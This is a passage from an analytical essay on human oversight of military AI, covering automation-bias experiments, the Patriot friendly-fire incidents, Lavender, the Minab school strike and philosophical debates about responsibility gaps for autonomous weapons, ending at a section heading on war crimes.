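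In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when a robot contradicted them, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, participants reversed their identification 67% of the time when contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

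"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this. The participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and they could not look at the symbol again. Those who changed their answer had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, against about 66 for those who kept theirs. Someone that unsure can reasonably defer to a partner who seems competent. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures, so we should not expect soldiers to reverse two-thirds of their decisions. But an officer who sees only a label and a confidence score can check as little as these participants could.

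### Do soldiers do better?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

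These percentages are low partly because they cover all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow the AI in about 8% of the rounds in which it was wrong, and civilians in about 18%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

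Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that distrust is a bigger problem than trust, but this figure is doubtful. The paper says the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the number expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

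The paper suggests that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but in its analysis neither a background in AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The experiment cannot show what about the cadets made the difference. They were also volunteers looking at pictures and were not under fire. The design could detect only errors of commission.

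*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a more military setting. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a simulated command post with an assistant that helped them validate targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose, on a five-option scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later to minimise civilian deaths.

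After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the opposite advice. Many cadets thus gave way to whichever adviser had spoken last. The robot swayed 20 of its 41 cadets and the human adviser 10 of 21, almost the same rate, so the cadets were not especially deferential to a machine. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. The dilemma also tested values, whereas someone approving a strike more often has to establish a fact, such as whether a building is still a barracks.

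### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

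The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the air. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

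The crew approved the launch, so they were in the loop. But the symbol and the unanswered query both indicated a missile, and the crew had no other source to consult. To save the Tornado, they would have had to distrust their equipment while it warned them that they were about to be hit.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, her order allowed it to fire, although she had not decided to fire.

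Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained why that habit was dangerous in Iraq. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Software that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as there were real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

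### Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, and the American Maven system are decision-support systems, not weapons like the Patriot. Evidence about them can help show whether human approval works, but it does not apply directly to autonomous weapons.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an article about Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The article reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the army knew, from checking a sample, that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

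If this is accurate, the check could catch only some errors. It would reveal that a flagged phone now belonged to a militant's wife, but not that it belonged to a policeman or a man with a similar name. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept, relying on a later Washington Post investigation.

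Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show how long they took, but the army has not published them. Kahn and colleagues' explanation is also weaker support than it may seem for the view that the approving officer really decided. If commanders had already decided how uncertain an identification could be, they had in effect accepted a certain share of wrong targets. An officer who then applied their threshold to one name after another had little left to decide, even if each approval took 20 minutes rather than 20 seconds.

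### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The most detailed account of how this happened comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

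The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls divided the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

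The outdated entry went into Maven, software made by the US company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. The government wanted an overwhelming first day, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. US Central Command, which ran the attack, was down from ten such specialists to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

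The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the intelligence. None of the experiments with civilians and cadets measured this kind of error, so the cadets' good results are weak evidence that they would have avoided it.

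How much AI contributed to the Minab school strike is still disputed. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications, but the article also cites former military officials who blamed people for feeding the system stale data. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not show that an AI independently decided to attack the school.

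These statements can all be true, because several people may have approved the target without any of them checking whether it was still military. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, which is a better question than whether a human had the final say.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, and had gone ahead despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission considered this recklessness,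 which is worse than negligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not been aimed at the compound next door and missed.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November. The mission's conclusion is therefore the latest official finding, but it does not have the force of a court judgment. The account of Maven's part in the strike still depends on anonymous officials' descriptions of a document that the public cannot read.

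### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system by absorbing the blame. People tend to blame whoever was nearest to the controls, even if that person could barely influence what the system did.

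One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators believed it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding the state of the reactor, though the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

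The Patriot crew would have been easy to blame in the same way, since they had a minute to decide, a wrong symbol on their display and orders to trust the machine. The British inquiry avoided this kind of blame by examining the classification criteria, the training and the missing radios as well as the decision to fire. A good investigation can thus reduce the risk that operators become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures elsewhere in the system.

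At Minab, the blame could fall on whichever officer last approved the target. The former officials who said that humans, not AI, were to blame may well be right, but those humans include the people who cut the civilian-harm teams, demanded 1,000 targets in a day and left an analyst's warning in a separate system. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that the errors critics blame on decision-support software are more accurately described as human errors, unless official procedures tell operators to follow the software's recommendations uncritically. That exception matters because an army that trains its crews to trust the system has come close to issuing such a procedure.

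Elish's idea explains who tends to be blamed for a mistake, but it doesn't establish who deserves the blame. Some supervisors have the time and information to prevent a mistake but are careless, and they should not escape criticism by pointing to the system's complexity.

### When supervisors do catch errors

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm and reported it as one. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

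Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and a second source of information. The cadets in the easier rounds could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, and they rejected most of the wrong recommendations. Even at Minab, an analyst seems to have noticed years before the strike that the site had changed. The failure was that this observation never reached the people choosing targets. But people also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did so in 1988 before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

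A good supervisor can prevent many wrong attacks. In the invented example of an area with 295 civilian vehicles, software that misidentified 1% of them led to 2.95 wrong attacks on average. If a person had to approve each attack and caught 92% of the wrong ones, roughly the cadets' rate, the average would fall to 0.24. If the person caught only 42%, the rate at which Holbrook's laboratory participants stood by their first answer, the average would be 1.7. Both averages would probably be higher in combat, because a vehicle that fools the software may also fool a person looking at the same image.

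Better software can make human supervision less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. An army may still be better off with the more accurate system, but it should expect its supervisors to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

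There are several ideas for keeping supervisors alert, but little evidence from armed forces on whether they work. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but neither Holbrook and colleagues' study nor the two studies with cadets tested them on decisions to use force. Explanations from the software are not a reliable substitute, since Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust.

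The risk of a forced delay depends on the target. A Patriot crew who wait an extra minute may die if the missile is real. The school at Minab was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years, so the attackers would have lost little by spending another hour on a recent satellite image. Armed forces could therefore require an independent check of every planned target on land, even if they can't require one for incoming missiles. At Minab, the attackers would have had to attack fewer targets on the first day or employ more people to check them.

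Software can also check people's decisions. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Some staff had wrongly assumed they would get such a warning. The function might save lives, but it also gives reviewers a better excuse to assume that somebody else has checked the target.

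Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, not whether a human or a machine decides. Armed forces could also test their supervisors beforehand. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and an army could do the same in exercises by adding schools, ambulances and outdated files to the list of proposed targets. The share of these false targets that officers rejected while working at wartime speed would show how reliable their approval was.

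## Can a machine's killing leave nobody morally responsible?

An officer who approves a school as a target without looking for a recent photograph deserves some of the blame for the deaths. It is much harder to say who deserves blame when everyone was careful. Suppose engineers build a loitering munition that attacks mobile rocket launchers. In realistic tests it mistakes none of 5,000 farm vehicles for a launcher, and government lawyers approve it. A commander sends it for twenty minutes over fields where the enemy has been firing rockets and her scouts have seen no civilians for two days. Then two farm workers drive out of a barn with a trailer covered in wet plastic sheeting. Low sunlight on the folds makes a pattern that nobody could have thought to test, the software classifies the trailer as a launcher, and the munition kills both workers.

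Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine has caused a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) reports that some scholars and campaigners expect an "accountability vacuum" when military AI lacks meaningful human control, but this is too sweeping because in many cases someone is clearly responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) points out that a programmer who deliberately sets a weapon on civilians is responsible. The strike in Minab probably does not raise the problem either, because satellite images had shown for years that the site was a school. The farm workers' deaths do raise it, because nobody acted maliciously or carelessly.

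### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for what happens when she uses it as described. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

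No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning while it works. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses and records how difficult each stretch was, so that it can avoid similar ground later. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover gathered the experience it relied on after landing. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible under the traditional rules.

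He also describes a simpler rover, which a technician steers by radio through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute delay. It too ends up in a hole, and Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. So machines that don't learn can also cause losses for which nobody is to blame, though learning machines might make such losses much more common. His argument applies best to weapons that keep learning in the field, but the munition in the example has fixed software. Its makers lack control in a weaker sense. They can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it, so they cannot list everything it would mistake for a launcher.

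### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His example is not a mistake. An aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they have surrendered and has its reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

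1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for it.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So it is wrong to fight with truly autonomous weapons.

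He defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that make this normal.

If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. The more a machine acts on its own experience, the less its makers can predict or control it, so blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. A commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks a truly autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its own targets and her orders only influence that choice.

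He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them into battle do not control them, but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow also concedes that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The munition over the fields is similar, since it matches objects to a profile and cannot decide to ignore a surrender. Software has since come much closer to the machine he imagined, but his argument as stated does not apply to a weapon merely because it searches for its own targets.

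### Those who launch the weapon

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a weapon's independence excuses the people who build or deploy it. The Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa abducted children, armed them and led them into killings, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for those deaths. Kony wanted the deaths, but Simpson and Müller think negligence would be enough to make someone responsible. For example, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

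The commander in the example was not negligent, however, so Simpson and Müller need another argument for her case, which they take from engineering. Every bridge has a tolerance level, meaning the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what greater strength would cost and who would suffer if it failed. A driver who takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons is at fault if it collapses, as is a builder whose bridge collapses because the concrete had too much sand in it. But if the bridge falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

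Simpson and Müller separate responsibility from blame. A company that sells a malaria drug knows that a few patients will suffer hallucinations. It is responsible for that harm and may owe those patients compensation, but it has done nothing wrong if the drug is safe enough and worth having. Likewise, they argue, the people behind a sufficiently reliable weapon are responsible for its errors but do not deserve blame, so a mistaken killing can leave nobody to blame.

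The weapon must be reliable enough to put enemy civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. An example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman shows why a lower death toll is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so that 40 of them will probably die.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
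| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raise that of the other million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and cut it to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The policy with 11 deaths is objectionable because it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of the others. The policy with 10 deaths is unequal, but it makes everybody safer. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would resemble this policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than before.

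This depends on what the army would have done without the weapon. If, as Heyns feared, the alternative to an unmanned attack is often no attack, then the farm workers would have been safer without the munition. Someone also has to decide what counts as reliable enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, worry that a standard based on what is technically feasible leaves this decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect. Courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define reasonable care, partly for this reason. Simpson and Müller offer a partial answer: governments should set the required level of reliability and license the weapons. But they say little about how to set that level for software whose mistakes are so hard to predict.

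Another reply is that a commander who can choose whether to deploy a weapon has control over whether it does harm. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) makes this argument, and Oimann lists him among several philosophers who look for a responsible person in the military hierarchy. The commander cannot control which vehicle the munition hits, but it would have hit nothing if she had not launched it. Similarly, someone who presses a button that kills one of two strangers at random has no control over which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible for the death.

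This is a good answer to the claim that commanders lack control. But responsibility normally requires knowledge as well as control, and Himmelreich sets knowledge aside. The man at the button knows that somebody will die, whereas the commander had good evidence that no civilian would. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* holds that commanders always remain responsible for how they conduct a battle, however accurate targeting becomes. That is a sensible rule for an army, since it stops commanders from blaming the software, but it does not follow that a commander deserves blame for everything that happens under her command.

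### Are there really any killer robots?

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is independent enough to excuse the people behind it but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) rejects this idea as incoherent. Robillard argues that either the weapon is a genuine agent and can be held responsible for what it does, or it carries out decisions that people made and built into it, and those people can be held responsible. In the example, people decided what a launcher looks like, how closely an object must match, and where to search.

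The dilemma works well for that munition but less well in general, because some agents seem not to be fully responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller accept that when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. If children can be agents without being fully responsible, Robillard needs to explain why no machine could be.

More recent work classifies uses of a weapon rather than kinds of machine. Nathan Gabriel Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones, and argues that even a weapon with nobody in the loop can extend its user's will and so be under meaningful human control. A commander who wants to destroy rocket launchers and sends a munition that finds them seems to be extending her will. If she told a more capable system to do whatever would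 weaken the enemy, she would be letting it decide what was worth attacking. It is easier to argue that she is responsible for the farm workers' deaths in the case of the munition, because they resulted from a failed attempt to do what she had chosen.

### Agreeing in advance to answer for it

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2013) accept that Sparrow's machine would break the ordinary links between people and the deaths it causes, but they think he overlooked a candidate for responsibility. A senior officer or politician could sign a "blank check", publicly agreeing beforehand to be responsible for whatever the weapons do, in return for the prestige of high office. Champagne and Tonkens compare the link between this person and the deaths to the one between a word and the thing it names, which exists only because people have agreed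 on it. They endorse the idea that someone could fairly answer for the weapons, but not the weapons themselves.

Blaming a person who did not cause a harm usually amounts to scapegoating. Champagne and Tonkens reply that it is fair if the person gave informed consent to take the blame. Consent does make it fair to demand an apology, a resignation or damages from that person, but it cannot make them blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son may be admirable, but a court that accepted her offer would be punishing the wrong person. Oimann makes a similar objection to arrangements like this, including proposals to make the operator or the state pay without proof of fault. Such schemes can settle who pays, but victims may still resent that whoever pays is not the one who did wrong.

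If a minister agreed in advance to take responsibility for any wrongful death an autonomous weapon caused, that agreement might do more good before a strike than after one. A minister who expected to lose office over the first such death would have a strong reason to ask for more tests.

### Could anyone punish the machine?

Sparrow's case against blaming the machine relies on a theory of punishment. He thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people could recognise. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. Engineers can destroy a robot, or restrict what it does, without giving anyone reason to feel this. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

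Sparrow adds that a machine that met these conditions would be a person, and an army would have to mourn its loss as it mourns a soldier's. Using such machines would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war, which was to avoid losing anyone whose death matters.

Courts do punish companies, which have no feelings. Champagne and Tonkens answer that a fine works because it hurts the people who own or run the company, and a munition has no shareholders. Making machines legal persons would not change this unless somebody stood to lose by it. Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann quotes, believes that sanctions on an artificial agent can make sense, such as restricting what it may do or rewriting the faulty code, and that a machine might learn from them. These are good ways to prevent further deaths, but replacing the munition's image classifier would do little to satisfy the families of the farm workers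 if they want somebody to face up to these deaths.

In a study that Oimann cites, psychologists found that people assign moral responsibility to robots, and assign more to robots that are more autonomous. This is worrying because an army could take advantage of it by describing its weapons as more autonomous than they are.

### Responsibility shared among many

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time, but a strike depends on the work of hundreds of people, including those who collected the training images, wrote the tests, approved the weapon and chose where to use it. When a group has plainly done harm but nobody can say how to divide responsibility among its members, political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Miller's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that the notion of collective responsibility could help with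 the responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens while a parent supervises. The robot may do most of the work, but people started the project, supervise it and can stop it, so he thinks they undoubtedly bear significant responsibility.

Oimann argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink to almost nothing when hundreds of others are also responsible, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If two people push a car off a cliff together, neither is only half responsible. She also distinguishes this problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap, because a group can still answer for the harm even when it seems unfair to single out any member.

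Sharing responsibility is most useful when many people have each done something slightly wrong. Suppose an engineer had skipped the sunset tests to save a day, a colleague had noticed but assumed someone else would object, and the commander's staff had failed to pass on a warning about glare. Each would deserve a little blame. An investigation that identified all three faults would be fairer than one that stopped at the commander, who might become the moral crumple zone for the others' mistakes. But in the original example, no individual did anything even slightly wrong. The army could still be at fault as an organisation if it employed careful specialists but gave none of them the job of checking what the tests had left out.

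### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs (2022) doubts that responsibility gaps are as troubling as most of this literature assumes. He asks those who worry about them to say more clearly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. He is not convinced that gaps would have bad consequences or that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war.

The worry about consequences is that people will take less care if they can legitimately escape blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this seriously, and add that victims may be less likely to receive compensation. But an army can encourage care without blaming anyone for accidents, for example by cancelling contracts when a weapon performs badly. John Danaher warns that people want to punish someone after a terrible event, and may settle on a scapegoat if there is no suitable culprit. That is a reason to explain to the public why nobody is guilty,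 but it would be odd to reject a safer weapon because people might react unjustly to its rare failures.

Sparrow starts from the worry about just war, and Königs seems right to resist it. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, but nobody was at fault for its errors, while somebody was at fault for most of the soldiers' errors. By Sparrow's reasoning, an army should send the soldiers. But being able to blame someone for most of the deaths is a poor reason to let more civilians die. Patrick Taylor Smith also points out that deaths for which nobody is accountable are routine in wars between human soldiers. The victims' families still have a claim to an explanation, but they can be given one even if nobody was at fault.

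### Four gaps

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken:

- Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, and depends on intention, knowledge or control. It is missing in the farm workers' case because everyone has a good excuse.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. The commander can tell the families why she launched the munition, but perhaps not why it took a trailer for a launcher.
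- Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question and judge them. A defence ministry may be unable to do this if a company keeps the software secret.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. Engineers neglect it if they assume that protecting civilians is the army's job. Soldiers may accept the duty but lack the training to use the weapon lawfully, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

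A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. If a minister accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, the public has someone to hold to account, but the minister may understand the software no better than the commander does. Engineers might even take less care once somebody else has promised to accept the consequences. Software that records which parts of an image led to a strike would help the commander explain it to the families, but would not show that anyone could have predicted the strike. A compensation fund could pay the families promptly while the company refused to show parliament its test results. Such secrecy does not depend on advanced technology. The Pentagon did not publish its findings on Minab, although no opaque algorithm prevented it from doing so.

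Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps with the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. The farm example suggests that they are too optimistic about culpability. People understood the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility for using it, so the strike meets the tracing condition. It fails the tracking condition because the munition responded to sunlight on plastic rather than to the commander's reason for attacking. But nobody knew this until the workers were dead, so the theory can explain what went wrong without showing that anyone is to blame.

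### An accident of war

Applied to the two deaths, the replies to Sparrow lead to different answers.

| Critic | Claim rejected | Who is responsible for the two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Müller | A weapon's autonomy excuses those who build and launch it | Those people, but they are blameless if the weapon was reliable enough |
| Himmelreich | Commanders lack control over the harm | The commander, if she also knew enough about the risk |
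| Robillard | A weapon can excuse people without being responsible itself | The people whose decisions it carried out |
| Champagne and Tonkens | There are no other candidates | Whoever agreed beforehand to answer for it |
| Miller | There are no other candidates | The people involved, collectively |
| Königs | A gap would be a serious moral problem | Possibly nobody, which need not rule out the weapon |

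Suppose an artillery shell had killed the workers instead. One of its fins broke because of a flaw too small for any inspector to find, and the shell landed 500 metres short of a real launcher. Most people would call this a terrible accident. The commander chose to fire, and her army owes the families an explanation and help, but she has done nothing to be ashamed of. It is hard to see why she would deserve more blame if the hidden flaw were in software.

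Unlike the shell, which missed its target, the munition hit exactly what it had selected. A closer comparison is a soldier who sees the trailer in bad light and honestly mistakes it for a launcher. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps in accountability for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist for human soldiers. Marta Bo, replying to him in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), agrees that such gaps exist but refuses to accept them as inevitable, and doubts that anyone can cleanly compare those for machines with those for soldiers. Her refusal is reasonable, but it is a reason to investigate everybody's mistakes better, not to object to machines in particular. The comparison is difficult partly because the soldier can say what he saw and tell the families that he is sorry. The munition can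 at best leave a recording, which might give investigators better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory but would give the families less of what they need.

Although nobody could have foreseen the error with this trailer in this light, the generals could have foreseen that there might be a few such deaths. The tests found no errors in 5,000 farm vehicles. If the test vehicles were typical and the errors independent, that result is still consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an error rate as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, an army whose munitions examined 10,000 farm vehicles over a whole war would make about six wrong attacks on average.

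This makes it hard for Sparrow's argument to succeed even against more advanced machines. He objects only to weapons that typically kill people without anyone being responsible for the deaths. But if such deaths are typical, their number can be predicted, and whoever deploys the weapon knowingly imposes that risk. Matthias would object that a statistic does not rule out error and so does not settle who is responsible. Although the statistic does not explain why these two people died, someone decided to accept about that many deaths and can be asked to justify that decision.

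An army can call an error unforeseeable only if it has looked hard for errors. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind a rival could lead armed forces to field systems before fully understanding their limits. If an error then goes unforeseen only because nobody took the time to look for it, the people who hurried the weapon into service share the blame.

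The excuse also works only once, because every munition with the same software is prone to the same mistake. After investigators find the cause, the army has to ground these munitions, restrict them or correct the software. If it keeps using them unchanged and another family dies in the same way, there will be people to blame.

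## When can an operator, commander or developer be convicted?

Someone can deserve blame for a death without having committed a crime. To convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did what the law forbids, with the state of mind (mens rea) it requires. Only people can commit war crimes, as the Geneva Graduate Institute notes, so if nobody had that state of mind, there is nobody to charge. This is true of many accidents involving autonomous technology. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, makes the broader claim that no human being has the mens rea for the crime when an algorithm carries out the conduct. That is too broad, because people can use an algorithm to kill civilians on purpose.

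National courts, including courts martial, have the main responsibility for trying soldiers. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can act when they fail to, mainly over crimes committed on the territory of its member states or by their nationals. Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that by 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. Any account of how judges would apply the law to such a case is therefore a prediction.

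### Two war crimes

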